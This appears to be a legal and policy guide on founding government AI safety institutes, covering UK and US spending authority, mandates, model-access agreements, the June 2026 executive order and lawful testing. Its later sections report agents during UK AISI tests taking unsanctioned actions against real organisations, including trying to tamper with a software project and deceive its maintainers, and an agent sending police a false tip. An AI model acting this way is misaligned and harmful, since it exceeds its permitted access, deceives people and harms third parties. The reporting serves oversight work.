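The institute's funding raises a separate difficulty. Parliament's annual Supply and Appropriation Acts grant each department a sum for described purposes, and in strict law that can be enough authority to spend it. But the Treasury and the Public Accounts Committee, the group of MPs that examines government spending, agreed in 1932 that a continuing service should normally have specific authority in another statute as well. This was meant to stop governments from funding permanent programmes solely through annual votes that Parliament has little time to examine.

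The Treasury keeps the rule in its handbook, *Managing Public Money*, with exceptions for

- routine running costs, such as pay and rent;
- contracts to buy goods or services;
- initiatives that last no more than two years;
- continuing services that cost less than about £2 million a year.

The two-year exception might have covered a short-lived taskforce, but it plainly doesn't cover an institute that is three years old and reports funding of £66 million a year. DSIT could argue that staff pay is a running cost and that rented computing power is an ordinary purchase. Research grants would be harder to explain this way.

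Section 5 of the Science and Technology Act 1965 is the natural source of legal authority for the institute's work. It lets the Secretary of State spend money provided by Parliament on carrying out or supporting scientific research, spreading the results and furthering their practical use. This clearly covers evaluations, research into better evaluation methods and grants to outside researchers. The Act predates frontier models by more than half a century, but its wording is not tied to any particular technology.

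DSIT does not seem to have said publicly whether the government relies on section 5. It cited no act when it set out the institute's mission and functions in 2023, and Kyle cited none in his statement or his letter. Departments seldom publish their legal reasoning, and there is no obvious sign that the institute lacks authority. Still, the founder of a similar institute elsewhere should ask for the legal basis for its spending in writing before the first large grant goes out. In Britain, a department's permanent secretary is personally accountable to Parliament for the regularity of its spending, and so has a strong interest in knowing the legal basis.

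In 1994 the High Court held that the Foreign Secretary had acted unlawfully in approving aid for the Pergau dam in Malaysia. He had a statutory power to fund development, but the court found the project too uneconomic to count as development. By the same reasoning, a power to fund research would not cover everything a safety institute might do. Kyle described the criminal misuse team's job as research, which fits section 5 well. If the team began helping the police with live investigations, the government would need a different legal power for that work.

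The move to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 makes it less clear who must approve the institute's research spending. Acts usually give powers of this kind to "the Secretary of State", which in law means any minister of that rank. The minister in charge of the Cabinet Office doesn't always hold it. A lawyer would check whether the government has transferred the section 5 power by order or whether a Secretary of State still has to approve the spending.

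### Legal authority in the United States

An American agency has no common-law powers of this kind to fall back on. It needs a statute for what it does and an appropriation from Congress for what it spends. NIST has a broad statute, under which the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, may take actions necessary and appropriate for the agency's purposes, including helping industry develop technology, developing measurements and standards, and making contracts and grants. This wording largely explains how two administrations could give the same unit such different instructions.

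Those purposes lean towards industry. The Department of Commerce's *National Institute of Standards and Technology* describes the agency as promoting American innovation and industrial competitiveness through measurement science, standards and technology. Lutnick's 2025 mandate therefore fit the agency's traditional role well, perhaps better than a safety mandate did.

Congress also added a section on AI to NIST's statutes through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, as Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* records. Under that section, NIST is to support standards for trustworthy AI and a voluntary framework for managing its risks. This gives the centre a firm legal basis for most of its testing, although Congress passed the Act almost three years before the institute existed and did not mention such a body in it.

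The same section requires NIST to support guidelines for detecting bias in training data and in AI applications. Lutnick's task list omits bias. He could legally leave it out of one unit's work, because Congress gave the job to NIST as a whole and NIST can assign it to another laboratory, but he could not cancel it. If all of NIST stopped this work, members of Congress could cite the specific instruction it was ignoring, whereas British MPs who regret the 2025 change can cite only a command paper from a previous government.

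Appropriations then set the practical limits. An agency may spend money only on the purposes Congress provided it for. The Antideficiency Act bars it from committing more money than it has, or committing money before Congress has granted it. The agency must formally report any breach to the President and Congress, and an official who breaks the rule deliberately can be prosecuted. If Congress does not appropriate money in time, most of the work that depends on that money has to stop.

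A statute can authorise more money than an agency receives. In the 2020 Act, Congress authorised $64 million for NIST's AI work in the first year and more in each year up to 2025. Authorising a sum only permits a later appropriation, and Congress often grants less or nothing, so a director can't sign a contract against the authorised figure. Congress's spending package for 2024 set aside up to $10 million for the new institute, and the centre still gets about that much.

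The table gives the likeliest source of authority for common tasks in each country.

| Task | Britain | United States | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model that its developer supplies | Common-law powers, with section 5 for the research spending | NIST's measurement and AI functions | The terms on which the developer consents |
| Paying outside researchers | Section 5 | NIST's power to make grants | The work must fit the purpose of the statute and of the budget |
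| Publishing voluntary guidance | Common-law powers | NIST's AI functions | Nobody has to follow it |
| Advising the rest of government | Ordinary departmental business | NIST's power to cooperate with other agencies | Ministers and agencies may ignore the advice |
| Making a developer hand over an unreleased model | No general power | No general power in NIST's statutes | Needs new legislation |

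Testing, grants and advice need little new law, which is why both governments could start so quickly. Proposals for compulsory access have to go through the legislature. In June 2026 Trump issued another executive order on advanced AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), but an order can direct federal agencies much more easily than it can bind private companies.

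### A mandate in statute

South Korea wrote its institute's mandate into law. Article 12 of the AI Basic Act lets the Minister of Science and ICT operate an AI safety research institute and defines the safety it is to pursue: protecting people's lives, bodies and property from the risks of AI, and keeping a basis for public trust in it. The article then lists the work, which includes

- identifying and analysing risks;
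- research on policy, and on the criteria and methods for evaluation;
- research on safety technology and standards;
- international cooperation;
- help with the Act's safety duties for developers of very large systems.

The government may fund the institute within the limits of the budget.

A Korean minister who wanted the institute to work only on security could change its priorities, but the statutory definition would remain until the National Assembly amended it. Critics could quote its words "lives, bodies and property" at budget hearings. Staff can also cite the definition when asked why they are working on an unfashionable risk.

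The protection has gaps. Under the article, the minister "may" operate an institute, so he is not obliged to keep a strong one, and the Assembly could deny it funding without changing the mandate. A list of research tasks does not guarantee access to any models. A statute can also go out of date, which is a real drawback in a field where the main worry may change within a year. The Korean drafters sensibly defined the goal broadly and left the choice of particular dangers to the institute, because a list of named weapons or types of model would have gone out of date much faster.

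### How wide the mandate should be

Kyle gave several reasons for narrowing the British mandate. He argued that people would expect such a body to work on serious dangers, that AI capabilities relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months, and that other parts of his department already dealt with bias. He also tied security to growth, arguing that Britain would not seize the benefits of AI unless it reduced the risks.

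A narrow mandate makes practical sense. Few people can test a frontier model for help with a biological weapon, and fewer still have the clearance to recognise a worrying answer, while universities can study biased outputs without that skill or clearance. An institute with about a hundred technical staff should probably start with the work that only a government can do. A narrow mandate is also easier to defend when the government changes, because bias and free speech divide political parties far more than nerve agents do. The American centre's tests for weapons risks survived a change of president that ended much of Biden's AI policy.

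The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of large technology companies, attacked the British change on the day it was announced. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf, based her criticism on the use of frontier models in defence rather than on the loss of the work on bias. She saw the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to such use. These models have security flaws, she argued, and adversaries may be able to extract sensitive training data from them. She feared that superficial checks done in the name of security would approve such systems before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators insulated from partnerships with industry.

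Part of this goes beyond what Kyle announced. His letter described the defence laboratory's role as helping to assess the scientific capabilities of AI models that could have both civilian and military uses, and a government can do that without putting a model into a weapons system. DSIT had also said in 2023 that the institute would not declare any system safe. Despite this, a company or a defence official can still cite a government test as reassurance. Khlaaf's point about industry is harder to answer. Kyle described the institute's work as "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with the leading developers, and an institute that needs a company's permission to run tests isn't insulated from that company.

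Narrowing the mandate also depends on telling security risks apart from other risks, and the American task list suggests this is hard. CAISI no longer has to look for bias in general, but it must look for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems. In September 2025 the centre measured how often DeepSeek's models repeated misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party, which is a test for political bias. A similar slant in an American model would fall outside this task, although it might well affect more American voters.

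Loss of control shows how a narrow mandate can stretch. In June 2025 it was doubtful whether an AI agent acting against its operator's wishes counted as a demonstrable risk. By October 2026 the centre was publishing advice on that problem with the National Security Agency and the federal cyber-security agency, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports. The advice covers agents that compromise the controls on them by taking significant actions nobody instructed them to take. Incidents that summer had demonstrated the risk. An institute that has to wait for an incident before it can study a danger will often be too late to prevent the kind of surprise that the British mission of 2023 set out to avoid.

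Other failures never become security matters. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes an agent that sent the police in Philadelphia a false tip about an unsolved killing. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told AP that there was still no standard way to test how safely agents behave, even when they book a flight. An agent may book the right seat but make a serious mistake in the process, and a tester who checks only the final answer will miss it. NIST's statutes are broad enough to cover this kind of testing, but the centre's mandate emphasises national security, which gives it little reason to make it a priority.

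Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group that works on technology, raised a further doubt with AP. He asked what government testing is for if the government encourages the largest companies to build their own evaluation systems and hire outside testers. A mandate should include an answer. The best one is probably what DSIT said in 2023, that some tests need secret knowledge and that the public needs evaluations independent of commercial pressure. This reasoning supports a focus on security, but also testing for any serious harm that a developer would rather not find.

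A founder can get most of the benefit of focus and still leave room for later problems by defining the mandate by severity of harm and keeping a separate list of current priorities, reviewed every year. Anyone who removes a subject from the mandate should also name the body that will take it over and check that it can. Kyle did name DSIT's Fairness Innovation Challenge and AI assurance work. But the Challenge supports outside projects on bias and discrimination, which cannot replace a team able to examine a frontier model before its release.

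## Getting access to models by agreement

Neither the British nor the American institute has a general legal right to access unreleased models, so each has to ask companies for access. A minister or the institute's director usually makes the request, and lawyers then put the company's answer in writing. The wording matters most when the company's interests change, for instance because a rival is about to launch or an early test has gone badly.

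Developers can also benefit from giving access. In September 2025 OpenAI credited the US centre's testers with finding two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. Together the flaws could have let an attacker take over a session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. By August 2026 the company was asking policymakers to give the centre more money and support, according to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, América TeVé's Spanish version of AP's report.

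### Four ways to put access in writing

The quickest way to get access to a released model is to buy it on the company's ordinary customer terms. These typically forbid attempts to bypass the safeguards, and the company can suspend the account of anyone who breaks them. A tester who asks a hundred questions about nerve agents looks much like a customer planning an attack. The company also receives every test question, because the model runs on its computers. Customer terms also don't provide access to models that aren't on sale yet.

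Companies usually want a confidentiality agreement, a binding promise to keep certain information secret, before they discuss an unreleased model. The agreement doesn't oblige them to hand anything over. A government body has to reserve the right to answer courts, legislators and freedom-of-information requests, and companies push to keep those exceptions narrow.

A memorandum of understanding records what the company intends to share. The British government published memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. They are short and mostly about growth, investment and public services, with a few sentences on UK AISI. Under its terms, the OpenAI memorandum is voluntary and not legally binding, and it provides for the company to share technical information with the institute. None sets a date by which a company must give the testers a model. Google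 DeepMind also announced a separate research memorandum with UK AISI, under which it would share proprietary models, data and ideas. The detailed terms on which the institute receives unreleased models remain secret, so the published texts reveal more about the political relationship between the government and the companies than about access.

American federal laboratories can also use a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA). Congress created CRADAs in the Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986, and the rules for them are in section 3710a of title 15 of the US Code. A laboratory and an outside partner agree on research that fits the laboratory's mission. The partner may contribute money, staff, equipment or intellectual property. The laboratory may contribute any of these except money, so it can't use a CRADA to pay a developer for access.

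Under the CRADA statute, the laboratory must not disclose trade secrets or confidential commercial information that it gets from the partner. It may also protect results of the joint work from disclosure for up to five years, if they would have counted as confidential commercial information had the partner supplied them. This protection reassures companies, but it could keep the findings of a safety test out of public view for longer than the model is in use.

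The partner may keep what its own employees invent, and normally gives the government a free licence. If a laboratory employee makes the invention, the partner can choose an exclusive licence within a field of use agreed in advance, and the government again keeps a free licence. Suppose a NIST scientist testing a company's model invents a better way to detect attacks on its safeguards. If the agreed field is broad, the company could keep the method from its rivals. The institute should therefore settle a narrow field before the work starts.

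NIST used a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) for the consortium of more than 200 organisations that it formed around the US AI Safety Institute in February 2024. Scale AI's partnership with the centre also appears to be a CRADA, judging by FedScoop's description. NIST called its August 2024 documents with Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda of understanding. Its May 2026 announcement refers only to "agreements", so outsiders can't tell whether either side could enforce them.

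| Instrument | Binding? | What the institute gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer terms | Yes | A released model, within the company's usage rules | No early access, and the company can close the account |
| Confidentiality agreement | Yes | A basis for seeing secrets | No right to receive a model |
| MoU | Usually not | A record of what the company intends to share | No claim if the company changes its mind |
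| CRADA | Yes | Joint research, with statutory protection for the partner's secrets | Only for US federal laboratories; the partner gets an option on some inventions |

A British institute that wanted something as firm as a CRADA would have to write its own research contract. It could do so, but no statute would fill any gaps in the contract. A sensible approach is to combine a short public MoU for the political commitment with a binding contract for secrecy, security and the handling of models. The company can then withdraw from future tests but remains bound by its duties over tests already under way.

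### What an access agreement has to settle

Lawyers can draft each term loosely to get a signature sooner, or firmly to leave less to argue about in the week before a launch. The firmer versions below are suggestions and do not come from any published agreement.

| Term | Loose version | Firmer version |
|---|---|---|
| Models and versions | "Major new models" | Any model that beats the company's best released one on agreed tests, and later versions with further training |
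| Timing | Before release | A month's notice, then a fixed number of days with a near-final version |
| Interface | An ordinary customer connection | High usage limits, full outputs and the model's written reasoning where it exists |
| Safeguards | As in the public product | One version with them and one without |
| Who sees the results | The government | Named teams, with a list of permitted uses |
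| Publication | When both sides agree | The institute decides, after the company has had two weeks to point out errors and trade secrets |
| Test methods | Not mentioned | The institute keeps its tests, and the company may not train on them |
| Security | Reasonable care | Approved premises, access logs and a deadline for reporting a breach |
| Liability | Not mentioned | Who pays for a leak or for harm to outsiders, and up to what sum |
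| Exit | Either side may leave at any time | Notice, completion of the current test, and secrecy duties that continue |

The wording on which models are covered is loose. In August 2024, NIST announced agreements for access to "major new models" from each company before and after their public release. A company could reasonably call a cheaper or faster version minor, even if extra training had made it much better at hacking. Defining a model by its launch is also a mistake, because a company can use a state-of-the-art model internally for months without releasing it. NIST noted that the US centre's evaluations up to May 2026 included such unreleased models.

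The way the institute accesses a model determines who holds the dangerous material. If the model stays on the company's computers, the company carries the risk of theft but can read the test questions, which is unacceptable when they are based on secret intelligence. If the weights move to a government site, the questions stay secret, but the government has to guard weights worth billions of dollars. The American agreements allow for classified testing, but NIST has not disclosed which tests need it.

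An agreement to test safeguards has to specify what kind of access the institute gets. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had given UK AISI non-public details of its safety systems, along with prototypes trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. The testers could then examine the model's knowledge and its defences separately. The prototypes alone would not have shown them how well the product's safeguards worked.

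A company will also worry about which officials read the results. Evaluators from other US agencies may take part in the centre's tests, including agencies that buy from the company or are investigating it. A clause limiting use of the results to safety and security purposes would help, though no government can sensibly promise to ignore an imminent danger that a test reveals.

Tests lose their value once developers train models on them. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models overfit to widely distributed ones, learning the test without gaining the ability behind it. Scale kept its chemistry test questions out of circulation for this reason. Models answered about half of those questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67 per cent. Those scores would mean little once the questions entered training data. An institute that runs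 its tests through a company's servers should therefore have the company promise to delete the questions afterwards.

A publication clause binds the developer, but no contract with a company can stop the institute's own government from blocking publication. After the June 2026 executive order, Senator Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that someone had directed the centre to stop publishing its findings (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction.

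Governments can't easily accept liability to a developer. A US agency can't offer to cover unlimited losses, because that would commit money Congress hasn't appropriated. In Britain, a department normally has to notify Parliament before it takes on an unusual contingent liability of £300,000 or more. A leaked frontier model could cost its developer far more than that, so the company will probably rely on strict security terms and accept a low cap on compensation.

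### Early refusals and later agreements

The chair's statement from the Bletchley summit of November 2023 recorded that governments and leading developers supported testing models before and after release, but it did not specify the details. In February 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that companies were pressing the British institute to explain which tests it would run, how long they would take and what would happen if it found a risk.

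That April, Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to launch new models and had not given the institute early access. Anthropic had released its latest models in March without pre-release testing by the institute, and only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded that pre-release testing was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out, and that the company was working on it with the institute. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to go through a separate process in every country and said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

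Clegg had a point, because ten institutes that each wanted three weeks with a model could delay a launch for months if they tested it one after another. Institutes can largely solve this by sharing the work. In June 2024 Anthropic let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, and the British institute shared the results with its American counterpart. The US institute announced its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that August. Before the end of the year the two institutes had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 ahead of their launches, so the difficulty Clark described, though real, was evidently manageable.

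UK AISI had tested 16 models by January 2025, a recovery from a poor start. This is weak evidence that it got early access, though, because most of those models may already have been on the market.

Later access was also uneven. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its public safety commitments over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the British institute only after releasing it in March, but maintained that outside testers had examined the model and that it was fulfilling its commitments. Google could be right, because a commitment to outside testing can leave the timing open. A term requiring access a fixed number of days before launch would have settled the matter.

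The agreements of 5 May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI brought the US centre's partners among the large developers to five. The other two, Anthropic and OpenAI, had renegotiated their August 2024 agreements, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Meta was not among the five, although Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concludes that every major American frontier laboratory now took part.

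Anthropic continued to participate even while it was in court with the Pentagon, which had designated the company a supply chain risk in March after it refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons. A testing arrangement can evidently survive a serious dispute with another part of the same government. But a company in such a dispute also has a strong reason to look cooperative, so Anthropic's signature is poor evidence that it was happy with the terms.

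The US centre's total of more than 40 evaluations by May cannot be fairly compared with the British 16, because the US figure covers both released and unreleased models and NIST did not say whether several tests of one model count once or several times.

The web page carrying the announcement had been removed six days after it was announced. Rozen's Reuters report, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026), said that the link first led to an error message and later to the centre's general website. The Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately respond to her questions, and the reason for the removal was unclear. The text survives in an e-mail bulletin that NIST sent to subscribers. Deleting an announcement doesn't cancel an agreement, and there is no sign that testing stopped. But NIST has not published the agreements, so the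 announcement was almost the only information the public had about them.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Some pages wrongly date it 21 May, probably because he had been due to sign a broader version that day. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made government review of models mandatory, and that the postponed draft gave the government 90 days with each model.

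Section 3 of the order gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how good AI models are at cyber operations, and to design a voluntary framework for companies whose models score highly enough. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials.

Under the framework a developer can

- ask the government whether a model in development is covered;
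- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, with protection for confidentiality and intellectual property;
- work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early, partly to strengthen the cyber-security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end on the date the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Many summaries describe them as the 30 days before public release, which can be much later. A company that gives banks and power companies access for a month before the public launch would have to give the government access about two months before the launch to allow the full 30 days. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered five would still comply with the order's wording.

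The order gives the US centre a small part. It puts the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge, and they need only consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, along with several White House officials. Tom's Hardware overstates NIST's role by listing it among the builders of the benchmark. According to the *Wall Street Journal* account in Gizmodo, some officials thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. The benchmark measures only cyber abilities, so it is narrower than the centre's work. A model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens could fall below the threshold.

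The order states that nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. A company may therefore decline to take part without penalty under the order, and the government gains no power to refuse a release at the end of the 30 days. But the clause does not limit powers under other laws, which the Commerce Department used in the same month to stop Anthropic from offering two models abroad.

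Critics doubt that the scheme will stay voluntary in practice. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called it voluntary in form but noted how many procedures it sets up around the NSA's benchmark and the review window. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in an interview quoted by Tom's Hardware that the choice of trusted partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon makes that fear plausible. As the order is written, though, the government only collaborates in choosing partners and has no veto.

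A developer should not rely on the order to protect its secrets because, under a standard closing clause, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. If an official leaked a model, the developer would have to rely on other law or a binding agreement of its own.

### What has happened under the order

The framework was ready by the 1 August deadline, but a White House official would not describe its contents or say when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 4 August officials went through it with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three sources for the decision not to publish it, and Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) also reported that decision. Only companies in the process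 would get the details.

Most public information about the framework comes from people at or near those meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either quality. It limits which government employees can access a model during the 30 days, and requires high-security storage and detailed access logs. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, and they urged companies to send versions as close as possible to the public release.

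The security terms are sensible and close to what any careful developer would demand. Leaving out open models is harder to defend, because nobody can recall them after release. The framework states that nothing in it restricts open models once they are released, but the government could have offered an early review without restricting them. The government could not have done much about Chinese developers in any case. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, says in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen.

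Secrecy has caused problems even for the invited companies. They had sent corrections to a draft, but officials at the August meeting did not let them scan or photograph the final text. They have had to work largely from memory, and their lawyers can't check compliance against the document. Another Axios *Scoop* (2026), from 9 September, reports that the companies still did not know how to approach the government, who would review the models or which models counted. One source described the definition of a frontier model as the government telling companies that they would know one when they were making one.

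Companies outside the discussions have a bigger problem. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports fears that they may stay out because they know too little about the terms. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". That goes too far as long as a company can decline without penalty. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports a more persuasive complaint from critics, who warn that Washington may be quietly deciding who gets a head start, since early contact with reviewers is useful to a company that wants government customers.

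Foreign institutes are in a similar position. In August, Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner, and Britain did not respond to its questions. The order does not require companies to delay foreign testers' access, but a company that wants good relations with Washington may well agree to a request like the one the White House reportedly made in September about British testers. An MoU with the British government gives the company no legal reason to refuse.

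CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. The White House told Axios that it was still working with industry on putting it into practice. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* had predicted that the scheme would mirror the evaluations already under way. By October, CNA described the US centre as having a role in it. The White House does not seem to have said how many models have gone through the process, so outsiders cannot judge whether the process has delayed a release or caught a danger.

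### Scheduling a 30-day window

In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden advises developers to consider whether their release timetables should allow for the government's 30 days. For example, if a company planned to give a model to trusted partners on 1 June and to the public on 15 June, the full window would open on 2 May, 30 days before the partner release.

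| Dates | Days | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 May | 3 | Connect to the model, check the logs and confirm which version it is |
| 5–18 May | 14 | Run the main tests, with and without safeguards |
| 19–25 May | 7 | Repeat surprising results and have experts examine them |
| 26–28 May | 3 | Write up the findings and give them to the company |
| 29–31 May | 3 | The company responds and makes urgent fixes |

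The timetable has no slack, even with weekends included as working days. It also depends on the company signing the agreement and the testers getting their clearances before 2 May. An institute that starts negotiating when the model arrives could easily lose half the window.

On 20 May the company sends a new version of the model, which it has trained further and which is noticeably better at programming. The main tests are finished, but they were run on a version the company no longer intends to release. The partners get the new version in twelve days, and the institute has three choices.

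The institute can ask to restart the 30-day window on 20 May. This would move the release to partners to 19 June and, if the company keeps two weeks between the stages, the public launch to 3 July. A company facing a rival's launch may refuse this 18-day delay.

The institute can instead keep the date and test less. It might spend one day connecting, six repeating the cyber tests, two checking the results and one writing, which leaves two for the company's response. This is a reasonable use of the time because better programming ability is likely to affect hacking most. But the findings on biology would still come from the old version, and the institute would have to state this prominently in the report.

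The third choice is to finish the original plan and ignore the new version. That produces a complete report on the wrong model, and the company could still mention in its publicity that the government had tested it.

The second choice is usually the best available under a voluntary scheme, because the order gives the institute no right to a longer window. A good agreement would settle the matter in advance. It could treat any further training as a material change and give the testers ten extra days with a version that arrives after the halfway point. It could also forbid the company from claiming that the institute tested a version it never received.

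Asking for near-final models, as the White House did in August, makes late changes less likely but leaves the company little time to fix anything serious. It would work better for the company to deliver the model twice. The institute could use an early version in April to set up its tools and look for major dangers, then spend the 30 days testing the version customers will get. The company would have to trust the testers with an unfinished model, and some companies will refuse.

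## Testing models within the law

A developer that lends a model to an institute consents to tests on its own property, but it can't consent for anyone else. If the model breaks into a hospital's network during a test, only the hospital could have authorized the intrusion. Nor can a company license a tester to create an illegal image.

Testers who work for a government have less protection than they might expect. British courts presume that a statute does not bind the Crown unless Parliament says so or clearly implies it. The Supreme Court applied that presumption in *R (Black) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2017), holding that the smoking ban did not bind state prisons. But an official who commits a crime is normally personally liable, and a minister's instruction is no defence. No court seems to have decided whether the presumption would protect a civil servant who tests AI models.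 American statutes more often list the agencies they exempt, mostly police forces and intelligence services.

### Computer misuse

The main British legal risk in cyber testing comes from the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Under section 1, it is an offence to make a computer do something in order to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Under section 17, authority must come from someone entitled to control that access. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that impair a computer, even if the person was only reckless about the damage. Section 3A also covers making or supplying tools for these offences, so an institute should think hard before it passes on attack software that an AI agent wrote during a test.

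The police and the intelligence agencies can hack lawfully with a warrant under Part 5 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. UK AISI cannot apply for one, and a scientist on loan from GCHQ cannot use GCHQ's powers there. Security researchers have long wanted a statutory defence for good-faith work. In February 2026 the minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament that the government was still reviewing the Computer Misuse Act (Parallel Parliament, *Cybersecurity*, 2026). Without such a defence, a researcher's good motives may persuade a prosecutor to drop a case, but they don't make the access lawful.

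The American equivalent is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 18 U.S.C. § 1030. It prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information, as well as several kinds of damage. Subsection (f) exempts the authorised investigative, protective and intelligence work of law enforcement and intelligence agencies. NIST is neither, so the US centre would need a qualifying agency to run the operation. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. But the department can withdraw that policy, and victims can still sue under subsection (g).

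President Trump's executive order of June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing § 1030 and the identity fraud and wire fraud laws against people who use AI for illegal access. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) sees this as a sign of growing attention to the misuse of autonomous agents. The order is aimed at criminals, but an official whose agent accidentally got into a bank's computer systems would be relying on prosecutors to distinguish that from a crime.

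Cyber testers stay within the law mostly by building a range, a simulated network that the institute controls and can therefore authorise an agent to attack. For anything outside the range, they need the owner's written permission or a technical barrier that keeps the agent away. Telling the agent to stay inside is worth doing and shows that the testers took care, but the agent may ignore the instruction.

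### UK AISI's runs of July 2026

In July 2026, UK AISI ran seven models on two of its ranges, 122 times in total, to compare the ranges. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents went beyond the test and took unsanctioned actions on the live internet aimed at real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The worst sequence was an attempt to tamper with a public software project and deceive its maintainers, which a human reviewer stopped.

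UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, although some actions had a limited effect, and it acknowledged that several cases had come close to causing harm. The testers had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the most the models could do. The agents did not break out of their test environment. Security staff noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and the institute ended every run within an hour. It later notified GitHub, which hosted the project, and other affected parties, and said it would ask METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, to review the incident. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second tester disclosed similar findings on the same day.

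UK AISI did not address whether anyone had broken the criminal law. GitHub confirmed that some of the actions violated its terms of service, which is not a crime in itself. An agent can't commit an offence because it isn't a legal person, so a prosecutor would have to consider charging the testers. A charge under section 1 would probably fail on the published facts, since nothing suggests the testers knew an agent would seek unauthorised access.

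Recklessness under section 3 is a closer question. In *R v G* (2003) the House of Lords held that a person is reckless if they are aware of a risk and unreasonably take it. UK AISI wrote that it had not anticipated behaviour of this severity. It had earlier judged open internet access an acceptable risk and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. This looks more like carelessness than recklessness. A tester who repeated the set-up today would be in a much weaker position, because the report is public and nine runs out of 43 is too many to dismiss as chance.

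Other details in the report would interest a court hearing a negligence claim. Nobody had specifically told the agents not to use their internet access against outsiders. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the permitted scope, although agents also misbehaved in some runs with proper instructions. The alarm came from general security monitoring, which was not designed to watch an evaluation in progress.

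UK AISI has since committed to justifying internet access each time, monitoring runs as they happen and checking that agents can solve each task in the intended way. These are good rules for any institute. The report's most useful principle is that containment should not depend on the model behaving well, and a lawyer would give similar advice.

### Chemical and biological tests

Asking a model how to make a nerve agent is very different from making one. In the UK, section 2 of the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 forbids anyone to develop, produce or possess a chemical weapon. Section 1 of the Biological Weapons Act 1974 does the same for biological agents and toxins of a type and in a quantity that have no peaceful justification. The main American provisions are 18 U.S.C. § 229 for chemical weapons and § 175 for biological weapons. All of these laws allow protective and other peaceful purposes,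 so a written set of questions such as Scale AI's DualChem should cause no legal difficulty.

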